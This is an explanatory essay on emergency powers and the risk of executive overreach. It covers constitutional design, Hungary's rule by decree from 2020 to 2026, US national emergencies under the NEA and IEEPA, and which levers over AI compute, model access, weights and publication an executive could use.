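# Emergency Powers over AI and the Risk of Executive Overreach

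## What emergency powers are and why governments might use them on AI

An emergency power lets the executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) do things that ordinary law does not allow, but only after someone declares a crisis or finds that one exists. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counts explicit emergency provisions in nine out of ten national constitutions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Officials, legislators and their critics now ask whether such powers could extend to the chips that run AI, the models themselves, and what their makers may publish.

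In the usual legal account, the first condition for declaring an emergency is that the government's normal powers are not enough. Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020), five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set this out during the pandemic in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*. They also hold that the purpose of declaring an emergency is to return to normal.

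### The six parts of an emergency power

Emergency laws vary widely in their wording, but six questions help explain how any of them works: what counts as an emergency (the trigger), who declares it, which powers the declaration unlocks, how long those powers last, who can end them, and who reviews their use. The same questions apply to a pandemic decree, a tariff or an order against an AI company.

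Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, compared forty constitutions and found that only two, those of Monaco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina, had no emergency provisions. In the rest, most emergency regimes cover war or the danger of it, internal crises that threaten the constitutional order, or natural disasters. Some provisions are much vaguer. Denmark's constitution, for example, lets the King issue provisional laws "in an emergency" when parliament cannot assemble, but it doesn't define "emergency". A government facing a dangerous AI system would have to classify it as one of the standard emergencies or rely on a vague provision.

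Alivizatos and colleagues would also reserve emergency rule for exceptional, short-term threats, not those endemic to modern societies, such as common crime. They admit that nobody can draw this line in the abstract. An ongoing cyberattack fairly easily counts as exceptional, but a steady rise in AI models' capabilities is much harder to classify.

The executive can often declare an emergency without anyone else's agreement. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency* (2011) examined 522 constitutions with emergency provisions. Of these, 49 percent either required no approval for a declaration or did not specify any, 27 percent required the consent of the legislature's first chamber, and 15 percent required the consent of both chambers. Bjørnskov and Voigt reason that each required consent makes an emergency harder to declare, so leaders who have to persuade more people should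 declare fewer.

The powers that a declaration of emergency gives a government range from modest to sweeping. Bjørnskov and Voigt identify four common ones: dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, taking or entering private property, and censoring the media. In the United States, emergency powers come from ordinary statutes and become available only after a declaration. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) puts their number at over 130, including authority to shut down communications facilities. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) requires the president to declare the emergency formally and name the statutes it activates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*.

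Drafters tend to take less care over how long an emergency lasts and how it ends. Johnson calls this the "exit problem" in *Permanent Emergency*, because constitutions set out who may declare an emergency, when and how, but then allow open-ended renewal. Even the index that Bjørnskov and Voigt use to score emergency constitutions has no item for how long an emergency may last. The standard remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

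A court or parliament may review whether there was an emergency, or it may accept the emergency and review only whether a particular measure was lawful. Alivizatos and colleagues want both courts and parliaments to review the declaration of an emergency as well as the measures taken under it.

South Africa's 1997 emergency law illustrates most of the elements of emergency powers. The president can declare an emergency by proclamation when war, insurrection, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens "the life of the nation" and ordinary powers are insufficient to restore peace and order. The proclamation cannot apply retroactively. The emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by at most three months at a time. The High Courts can rule on whether the declaration itself was valid, subject to confirmation by the Constitutional Court.

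### Why constitutions allow such powers

The main reason is speed. A bill has to pass through committees, debates and usually two chambers. Regulation is hardly quicker. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects and answers public comments, publishes a final rule, and then waits at least thirty days for it to take effect. But after a flood, rescuers may need to cross private land and commandeer boats the same afternoon. Protect Democracy says Congress delegated emergency authority to the president for this reason. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, also accepts that a president may need greater powers than normal when events unfold quickly.

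People have long disputed how much more power a government should have in an emergency. Alexander Hamilton, whom Horváth quotes, thought the dangers to nations so varied that "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power responsible for meeting them. *Contracting for Catastrophe* gives a more cautious answer by asking what rational individuals would agree to in advance. They would want a government that can react quickly, since nobody foresees every catastrophe. But they would also know that people overreact, so they would require many players to consent to a declaration of emergency, give the government relatively few extra powers, and hold it to account afterwards.

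Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 in up to 122 countries. They found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after allowing for how many people each disaster had affected. They had expected fewer. The explanation they consider most plausible is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. The evidence is limited, since countries with permissive emergency constitutions may differ from others in ways the statistics miss, and natural disasters don't represent every kind of crisis. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that extra emergency powers save lives.

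### Four ways they go wrong

Executive overreach is the use of a power beyond its legal limits, beyond its purpose, or for longer than the crisis requires. It usually takes one of four forms.

One problem is that governments can declare emergencies for reasons that have little to do with how bad things are. *This time is different?*, a study of the first wave of the pandemic, found that the severity of a country's epidemic was irrelevant to whether its government declared a state of emergency. The main factor was how much discretionary power the government stood to gain. Protect Democracy gives an American example, the emergency that President Trump declared at the southern border in 2019 after Congress had refused to fund a wall.

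Governments sometimes respond to a real emergency with measures unrelated to it. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that censorship was probably the most frequent misuse of power during the pandemic, and that some governments suspended their legislatures or courts. Closing a courtroom may have had a health reason, but silencing critics is harder to defend on those grounds. Some legal systems guard against this with a germaneness rule, which requires each measure to serve only the declared emergency.

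The most visible failure of emergency powers is that governments keep renewing them. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, though the provisional legislature of that year meant it to be temporary. Emergency regulations expire after three months unless the legislature extends them, but the continuing state of emergency authorizes new ones. According to Johnson, renewal became routine, and governments came to use emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security. In 2022, many members of Liberties, a network of European civil liberties groups, reported that their governments had kept Covid powers after the crisis had passed. Liberties' leading example was Hungary's rule by decree.

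The fourth failure is that emergency powers become ordinary law, which is easy to miss because the emergency itself formally ends. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015, at first for 12 days, and renewed it until 2017. Johnson recounts that just before it expired, parliament wrote several of its powers into permanent law, including powers to restrict people's movement and close places of worship. A sunset clause doesn't prevent this, because it ends only the emergency power and not the statute that replaces it.

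Such complaints are now common among American lawyers. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue in a chapter that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has objected to a situation where "everything is an emergency" (Somin, *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, 2026).

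### What an executive could control in AI

An order about AI has to target something specific. The five main possible targets differ greatly in how effectively an order can control them.

Compute means the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these perform. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes at least tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city. They are hard to hide because each has an owner, a building permit and a grid connection, and is visible on satellite images. Officials can send an inspector or, if necessary, have the power cut. Because chips are physical, the government can also take them from their owner. Chips are scarce, and only a few firms can make replacements.

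Access to a running model is the next point of control. Most people use frontier models by sending requests over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can therefore cut off one customer, one country or everyone, often within hours, and can restore service just as quickly. In June 2026, a US government order took two Anthropic models offline.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run a copy. An order to lock down the weights or hand them over may work well while they are only on the developer's own machines, but it is less effective once copies exist elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer has posted the weights for anyone to download, no government can find every copy. Compute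 still matters then, because serving millions of users takes a data center, though running a single copy may take only one well-equipped server.

Company secrets include training methods, safety test results and incident reports. The state might order a company to disclose this information to officials, or forbid it to tell anyone else.

Publication covers papers, code and the release of weights. A useful idea about training may fit in a paragraph, and researchers take such ideas with them when they change jobs. Where the law permits, the government can block a paper before publication, but it cannot take back the ideas once people have read them. Published ideas can also weaken control over compute, since a more efficient training method lets a developer do the same work with fewer chips.

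So the few large sites are the easiest to control, and copied weights and published ideas are the hardest. A cloud data center may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer, though, and an order to close it would cut off all of them.

Governments might not need new kinds of emergency power to act on AI. The power to requisition property, which drafters wrote with boats and trucks in mind, could in principle extend to a data center, and the power to censor media could extend to a technical paper. Lawyers and courts would have to work out whether a given statute extends that far.

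### How the question became current in 2026

Some governments began planning for AI emergencies before any had occurred. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery, but the concrete mechanisms for applying the first two to AI were still being developed at the time.

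The argument became public in the United States in the autumn of 2026. In October, Kevin Frazier warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that fear of AI could normalize state and federal emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." Sanders pointed to recent outages that had disrupted banking, air travel and email, and said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in infrastructure. The Trump administration maintained that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

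The speech had no legal effect. No vote followed it, and only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the NEA, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders was asking for ordinary legislation, which would leave the decision with Congress, whereas a declaration under the NEA would have handed powers to the president. His office announced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems with abilities beyond those of humans, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Sanders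 plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

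## Hungary's rule by decree after March 2020

Hungary's government ruled by decree almost continuously from March 2020 to May 2026, citing first Covid-19 and then the war in Ukraine. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) found no other European country except Ukraine that had kept an emergency regime for so long. The government mostly followed the formal procedure, and its majority in parliament could change any rule that got in the way.

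Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010. His party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. That constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011, set out six emergency regimes. One of them, the state of danger, was for natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the government could declare it without parliament's prior consent.

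Orbán's government had already declared a "state of migration emergency" in 2015, under an ordinary statute that set triggers such as a monthly average of more than 500 asylum seekers a day. According to Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, the government kept renewing it every six months for years after the conditions were no longer met.

### How Act XII got around the 15-day rule

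The government declared a state of danger on March 11, 2020. Under Article 53 of the constitution, as it then stood, this let it issue decrees that suspended Acts of Parliament or departed from them. The government also decided when the state of danger would end. The main time limit was on the decrees, each of which lapsed after 15 days unless the government extended it with parliament's authorization. If parliament did nothing, a decree would therefore expire without a majority having to vote against it.

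On March 30, Hungary's National Assembly passed *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus*. Section 3 authorized the government to extend its emergency decrees, both existing and future, until the end of the state of danger. The constitution still contained the 15-day rule, under which decrees lapsed unless parliament authorized an extension. But the Act gave that authorization in advance, so decrees could stay in force without further action by parliament. The Act had no sunset clause, and only the government could declare the state of danger over.

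Mészáros reads the 15-day rule as requiring parliament to renew each decree explicitly. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025), in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)*, also hold that the Act conflicted with the constitution. A defender of the Act could answer that the constitution required parliament's authorization but didn't fix when parliament had to give it. That reading is possible, but it leaves the 15-day limit with very little effect, since one vote can then cover decrees that no legislator has seen.

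The best argument for the Act is in its preamble, which warned that the epidemic might prevent parliament from sitting. If enough legislators had fallen ill or gone into quarantine, every curfew and hospital order could have lapsed within 15 days. But parliament kept sitting throughout, and it could have dealt with this risk more narrowly, for example by authorizing extensions only while it was unable to meet, or only until a fixed date. The opposition asked for a time limit. *Hungary's Enabling Act* (Uitz, 2020) recounts that Orbán refused one on principle, arguing that parliament could revoke the authorization whenever it liked. France's health emergency law of the same month initially allowed two months, and Romania's parliament approved 30 days.

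Section 2 of Act XII contained a germaneness rule, which allowed extraordinary measures only to prevent, control and eliminate the epidemic and to avert its harmful effects, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate. But "harmful effects" is a broad phrase, and the same section listed the stability of the national economy among the things the government could protect. The Act also cancelled by-elections and suspended referendums until the state of danger was over.

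The constitution allowed a state of danger in the event of "a natural disaster or industrial accident endangering life and property" and did not mention pandemics. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján therefore call the March 11 declaration formally unconstitutional, even though parliament approved it. They explain that after communist rule ended in 1989, the drafters of the earlier constitution defined each emergency precisely so that no government could use a catch-all clause, and the Fundamental Law kept a similar system.

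An epidemic is arguably a natural disaster in the everyday sense. Uitz notes that the disaster legislation the government relied on did cover epidemics, but a statute can't widen a constitutional trigger. The majority later rewrote the constitutional clause to cover any "serious incident endangering life and property", which suggests that the old wording was not clearly wide enough. A government that declared an AI emergency under a similar closed list would face the same objection.

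### The falsehood offense and the first decrees

In the last section of the Act, the Hungarian National Assembly amended the Criminal Code to punish falsehoods during any "special legal order", the constitution's collective name for its emergency regimes. A person committed a felony by telling a large audience an untrue fact, or a true fact in misrepresented form, that was "capable of hindering or preventing the efficiency of protection". The penalty was one to five years in prison. The text did not require actual harm or expressly require that the speaker knew the statement was false.

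A government in an epidemic has reason to worry about rumors, since people who believe in a false cure or a false all-clear may infect others. Uitz was concerned about the offense's effect on criticism of the government. Justice minister Judit Varga had dismissed critics of the Act as spreaders of "fake news", and a journalist who heard this might reasonably wonder whether a prosecutor would say the same of an article about hospital shortages. As drafted, the offense was not limited to Covid-19 and would apply again in every later state of danger.

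Some early measures put the army into civilian institutions. Uitz reports that the military identified 139 essential companies in mid-March and took over management in 84 of them, and that by the end of the month 51 of the country's 108 hospitals had a military commander. These measures were at least plausibly connected to keeping supplies and hospitals going.

The decree on the town of Göd, near Budapest, had only a weak connection to the pandemic. Samsung wanted to make a large investment there, and the local authorities opposed it. In April 2020 the government used an emergency decree to designate a special economic zone within the town, saying this would protect more than 1,500 jobs and create over 2,500. According to Horváth, a deputy state secretary later said that the government had not wanted to lose an investment of that size during the downturn. The downturn was real, but the dispute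 over the investment was not about health.

The government did sometimes retreat. At the start of April it proposed a bill to put elected mayors under the supervision of government-appointed committees, but withdrew it after an outcry at home and abroad. Uitz points out that this was possible because people can oppose a bill before it becomes law, which they cannot do with a decree.

### June 2020: one emergency ends and another begins

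The state of danger ended on June 18, 2020, less than three months after Act XII took effect. Parliament had prepared for this with two laws, one of which ended the spring's emergency arrangements. The other, the Transitional Act, had 410 articles and amended dozens of statutes. According to Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, it also carried a number of emergency provisions into ordinary law.

Among other things, it amended the health care law to create a "state of medical crisis", which the government declared at once. This allowed the government to suspend any institution, program or activity that might spread the epidemic. Mészáros objects that because this emergency power was in ordinary law rather than the constitution's chapter on emergencies, it lacked that chapter's guarantees. The power was also weaker than the one it replaced. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján note that the government could not use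 it to restrict fundamental rights beyond what the constitution allows in normal times.

Before the promised repeal, three Hungarian rights groups called it "nothing but an optical illusion" in the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Never-ending story?*. They predicted that the new laws would let the government rule by decree again, indefinitely and with fewer safeguards. They were right that rule by decree would return, but it returned mainly through a new state of danger rather than the medical crisis. The government declared the state of danger when the second wave of infections arrived in November 2020.

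This time the law that authorized decrees in advance had a 90-day sunset clause, which Mészáros attributes to international criticism of Act XII. When the 90 days ran out in February 2021, the government declared a state of danger again and renewed the restrictions. Parliament passed another enabling act, valid until May 22, and then extended it three times, finally to June 1, 2022.

The extensions did not follow the course of the epidemic. The government lifted nearly all restrictions in the summer of 2021 and exempted large public events from those that remained, including a hunting exhibition that drew 616,000 visitors by the government's count, but the state of danger stayed in force. Unlike Act XII, the sunset clause required parliament to vote on extensions, and the majority approved them each time.

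### From the pandemic to the war

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, while Hungary's Covid-19 state of danger was still in force. Over the next three months the government issued 44 emergency decrees, and Horváth finds that at least two thirds of them clearly dealt with the war. These helped refugees find work and housing, capped fuel prices and restricted grain exports. Many were sensible responses to a neighbor's war. Horváth doesn't question their legitimacy as policy, but objects that the government cited the pandemic as the legal ground for all of them, though the enabling acts allowed decrees only for dealing with the pandemic.

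On May 3 Varga submitted a constitutional amendment that added war, armed conflict or humanitarian catastrophe "in a neighbouring country" to the grounds for a state of danger. She argued that the war had caused a humanitarian situation unseen since the Second World War and that the country needed to be able to respond quickly (Mészáros 2022, *Never-Ending Exception*). On the day parliament adopted the amendment, the government declared a state of danger because of the war. The new state of danger took effect on May 25, a week before the Covid-19 one ended, and a further decree carried 37 pandemic-era decrees over into it.

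Hungary borders Ukraine and took in refugees, so its claim to face a real crisis had some basis. But Poland and the Baltic states, which Horváth considers more directly affected, managed without declaring a state of emergency. Even after three years of war, the Hungarian government had never explained why ordinary legislation was not enough.

Parliament had meanwhile rewritten the whole constitutional chapter on emergencies. It adopted the amendment in December 2020, during the second wave, and the new rules took effect on November 1, 2022. They were stricter in one respect, since a state of danger now lasted 30 days and the government could prolong it only with the authorization of two thirds of the members of parliament present. Under the old text, parliament had voted only on extending decrees, not the state of danger itself.

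In other respects the new rules were looser. They removed the 15-day limit on decrees and allowed each extension to last up to 180 days. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights organization, pointed out that there was no limit on the number of extensions. The old disaster law had contained a closed list of measures, such as curfews and evacuations. The new statute instead named broad fields, among them "economic freedom" and "the operation of the State and local government", and ended with any other matter "directly related" to the crisis. Horváth quotes an expert commentary that defends this approach on the grounds that the old list had needed ad hoc additions whenever something unexpected happened. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) thought the new wording was too general to meaningfully limit the government.

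Horváth compared the three most recent laws authorizing extensions of the emergency, as of early 2025, and found them almost identical in wording. In each, parliament stated that the war's consequences for Hungary "have not changed in the recent period" and granted the full 180 days. Parliament was reviewing the emergency twice a year, as many reformers would wish, but the review had become a formality.

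### What the decrees were for

The best evidence on how the government used its power comes from Horváth's database of all 3,160 government decrees between March 11, 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 1,081 were emergency decrees, and 455 of those departed from Acts of Parliament. They overrode provisions of 224 different Acts, for a total of 769 departures. The Electricity Act had the most, with 37, followed by the Public Finance Act with 30. The main Act on health care had nine.

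Horváth found more than a hundred emergency decrees with no apparent connection to the pandemic or the war. During the pandemic, one of them let local councils regulate air pollution from households, which in effect allowed people to burn garden waste. In 2023 the government cited the war when it cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 percent. Another decree that year let a Catholic diocese cut down trees on the building sites of church schools.

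Other decrees affected people's ability to oppose the government. In February 2022, shortly before a general election, the government used an emergency decree to restrict teachers' right to strike, citing the pandemic as the legal ground. In April 2023 it cited the war to allow public hearings without the public physically present. Residents of several towns had been using such hearings to protest against planned battery factories.

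The government's reasons are hard to check because it rarely published any. A ministerial rule exempted emergency legislation from the usual duty to publish an explanatory memorandum, and Horváth found memoranda for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees. The memorandum for the teachers' strike decree opened with an attack on left-wing unions for not striking in 2010. It mentioned epidemic rules but did not explain how limiting strikes would protect anyone's health.

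The figure of a hundred decrees unrelated to a crisis needs some care, because Horváth gives examples rather than a full list. Deciding whether a decree is unrelated also takes judgment, especially for taxes and prices, since the law named economic stability as a legitimate aim. A hundred is also less than a tenth of the total. The government's use of emergency decrees broadly followed the severity of each crisis. They made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic and under a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. Horváth also thinks it an overstatement to say that Hungary was governed entirely by decree, since parliament kept legislating. The data support the narrower charge that the government used emergency decrees to respond to real crises and also for many other purposes.

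### The government's defense

In March 2020 Varga said that the authorization was limited in scope and time, that parliament could revoke it at any moment, and that its sole purpose was to save lives. The government could also point out that Act XII kept the Constitutional Court open, with online sessions if necessary, and that the state of danger ended less than three months after the Act took effect. According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), cabinet minister Gergely Gulyás predicted in 2020 that the special legal order would end "sooner than in most European countries".

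Most of this was accurate in the summer of 2020. People who had compared Act XII to the German Enabling Act of 1933, which gave Hitler's cabinet the power to legislate, had to explain why the government had given the power back. But the defense works only if the first state of danger is considered alone. The government declared another within five months, and Hungary then remained under successive states of danger until 2026.

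Parliament had a legal right of revocation, but using it required a majority, which the government held. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján call this control symbolic and report that parliament did not examine whether any of the emergency decrees was necessary or proportionate. Given the same majority, the 15-day rule probably would not have ended many decrees either, but it would have forced the government to defend them in public at regular intervals. The Helsinki Committee counts the loss of that debate among the main harms to the opposition.

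The Constitutional Court stayed open but did little to check the decrees. The governing majority had elected all its members, and Uitz predicted in 2020 that individuals would find it very hard to bring a challenge. Figures for 2025 in the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) support that prediction. The Court considered 24 cases on emergency measures that year and decided none on the substance. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had since repealed the measure. A decree could therefore apply for months and be repealed before the Court ruled on it.

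A further constitutional amendment took effect in January 2026. *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers* (Hetzmann, 2025) explains that the government could from then on override Acts by decree only with explicit authorization from two thirds of parliament and for a fixed period. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called this safeguard "largely illusory", since the governing parties held a two-thirds majority.

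A decree of February 3, 2026 supported that view. At least four municipalities, including Budapest, were suing the central government over the "solidarity contribution", a tax it levies on local governments. All were led by opposition politicians or independents. The decree ended the lawsuits at once and required the municipalities to pay in full for 2023 to 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the government justified the decree by citing the state of danger over Ukraine.

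The courts did resist this decree. Two days later the Budapest Metropolitan Court declared that it violated judicial independence and the right to a remedy, and kept its next hearing as scheduled. The National Judicial Council, a body that judges elect, challenged the decree at the Constitutional Court on February 19. On May 6 the Constitutional Court retroactively annulled the provisions on the court cases. By then Orbán had lost an election and the state of danger had a week left. The judges might have ruled the same way if he had won, but the ruling is weak evidence of how they would have treated a government that was staying in office.

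### How the state of danger ended

The last extension, which parliament authorized in October 2025, ran until May 13, 2026, past the general election due in April. Gulyás denied that the extension was connected to the election and noted that Hungary had already held local and European elections under the state of danger. In Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025), the co-chair of the Helsinki Committee said the government could not postpone the vote but could change electoral rules by decree, and even redraw districts, though the co-chair did not expect anything so drastic.

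Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 12 election, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. Voters were able to remove the government even though it had ruled by decree.

Emergency decrees lapse when the state of danger ends, which created a problem for Tisza after it won the election. The party counted at least 160 decrees still in force, on matters from fuel prices to farmers' debts. Its leader, Magyar, asked Orbán's outgoing government to extend the state of danger until May 31 so that the new government would have time to amend the legislation. The outgoing government declined, which left the new parliament four days between its first sitting and the expiry date.

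Parliament used that first sitting, on May 9, to turn emergency decrees into statute. It bypassed its standard procedure to hold the vote, which was 190 to six, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). Despite that title, the state of danger expired on May 13. The new government did not extend it, and the new law took effect the next day. "We are returning to normality," Magyar said, according to the news agency Bernama.

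Parliament sorted the rules into temporary and permanent ones, according to the law's official explanation in *Indokolások Tára* (2026), a supplement to the government gazette, Magyar Közlöny. Farmers hit by frost or drought kept their pause on loan payments until November 30, 2026, and those hit by foot-and-mouth disease until June 30, 2027. The regulated fuel price also stayed temporarily. Other rules became part of ordinary law, including one that put juvenile detention centers under the minister in charge of prisons.

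Orbán's majority had also turned emergency measures into statute. The Commission lists two laws from 2025 that did this, and it criticizes the practice because the government had presented the measures as answers to a temporary situation. Hungary's case only partly resembles that of France, which wrote some of its emergency police powers into permanent law in 2017. In May 2026, Hungary kept mostly the content of particular decrees, such as a price cap or a loan moratorium, and the government lost the power to issue new decrees that override Acts of Parliament.

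The migration emergency of 2015 outlasted both the pandemic and the state of danger over Ukraine. It was still in force when the Commission published its report in July 2026, and was due to expire on September 7.

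## US national emergencies and their yearly renewal

In the United States, a national emergency lasts for a year, and the president can extend it a year at a time by publishing a short notice. Congress doesn't have to vote, whereas Hungary's parliament eventually had to vote on each extension of the state of danger. The oldest US emergency still in force began in 1979.

### The emergencies nobody had ended

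The power to declare economic emergencies grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), which Congress passed in 1917 to control commerce with the country's enemies in the First World War. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history for the Congressional Research Service, describes how presidents came to use TWEA in peacetime. In March 1933, during a banking panic, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for four days and cited TWEA as his authority. The legal basis was doubtful because the country was not at war and most of the transactions were domestic. Congress ratified the closure three days later. The House had no copies of the bill and passed it after 38 minutes of debate, working from a draft that the Speaker read aloud. From then on, presidents could use TWEA in wartime or in any other national emergency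 they declared.

The amended Act set no time limit on such emergencies and gave Congress no way to end them. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy still relied on Roosevelt's banking emergency when they regulated gold around 1960. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 over the Korean War, and later presidents relied on it to sanction Cuba, Vietnam and Cambodia. President Johnson also used it in 1968 to limit American companies' investment abroad.

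In the early 1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias found four national emergencies still in effect, the oldest from 1933, and at least 470 statutes that gave the executive extra powers without a time limit. Mathias observed that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency government.

Congress responded with two laws. The NEA of 1976 ended the old emergencies, except those that relied on TWEA, and set rules for new ones. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) limited TWEA to wartime and gave the president a narrower set of economic powers for peacetime emergencies. The House committee behind IEEPA wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

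Congress also let presidents keep using TWEA against countries they were already using it against in July 1977, as long as they renewed the authority. One of these programs, against Cuba, is still running. In August 2026 President Trump extended that authority until September 14, 2027, according to *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year* (Colon, 2026).

### What a declaration requires

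The NEA doesn't define "emergency". The president decides that one exists, without needing approval from Congress, then sends Congress a proclamation and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A proclamation that names no statutes has no legal effect, as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trumps Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

An emergency declaration unlocks 130 or more powers, many of which have their own conditions. But Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions with no meaningful restriction on when the president may use them, except that an emergency must have been declared.

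IEEPA, the statute that presidents cite most often, is stricter on paper. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or regulate almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, for example by freezing a bank account or forbidding an export. When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it left out TWEA's powers to seize property and to regulate purely domestic transactions, though in 2001 it restored the power to confiscate property in cases of armed attack. Congress also exempted many exchanges of information. The president is supposed to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA, and must report to Congress every six months afterwards.

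An emergency ends when the president or Congress terminates it, or on its anniversary if the president has not given notice that it continues. These notices can be very brief. President Carter declared the Iran emergency in 1979, ten days after Iranian militants took the staff of the US embassy in Tehran hostage. In the latest renewal, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump extended it for a 48th year on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still implementing their agreements of January 1981. Those agreements freed the hostages and set up a tribunal for claims between the two countries, so there may well be unfinished legal business, but it is hard to call that an emergency in the sense the House committee had in mind.

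The NEA also requires each chamber of Congress to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency every six months. For decades Congress ignored this requirement. Casey and colleagues found that it never voted to terminate an emergency between 1976 and 2019. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that an emergency continues even if Congress misses the deadline.

### How Congress lost its veto

Under the original NEA, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. Congress could therefore end an emergency that a president was abusing, even if the president objected.

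The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives overruled the judge under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution under the NEA passed both chambers but never reached the president, so it was unconstitutional too.

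In 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. So 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force with the president's support, even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it. Hungary's later rules, by contrast, required a two-thirds vote to continue an emergency.

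After *Chadha* prevented Congress from ending an emergency without the president, Congress could still have made emergencies expire unless it passed a law to extend them, as several reform bills would now do. Instead, it changed the type of resolution needed to end an emergency and left the president in charge of renewal.

### The border wall votes of 2019

The first real test came on February 15, 2019, when President Trump declared a border emergency after Congress had granted only part of the money he wanted for the wall. The declaration activated a statute that lets the president spend money meant for other military building projects on military construction that Congress has not authorized. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that the president alone decided whether there was an emergency, what response it needed,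 how much money to move and when the emergency would end.

Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, with twelve Republican senators in favor. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On March 26 the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds.

Congress tried again in the autumn. The Senate passed a second resolution by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174. Trump vetoed this one as well, and the Senate's override vote, 53 to 36, was seven votes short. The border emergency lasted until President Biden ended it when he took office in January 2021. Trump declared it again when he returned to office four years later.

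The National Emergencies Act (NEA) gives the responsible committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency, a deadline meant to stop congressional leaders from preventing a vote. In March 2025 the House avoided this deadline by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies declared on February 1, which Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canadian emergency, but the House did not vote on the resolution that year.

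The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* has 91 entries up to late June 2026. Congress ended only one of these emergencies, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. The House voted 229 to 197 for the resolution to end it, and the Senate voted 68 to 23. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, having already planned to let the emergency end a month later. Casey and colleagues note that, as of January 2024, no emergency declared under the NEA had ended without the president's assent.

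### How many emergencies are in force

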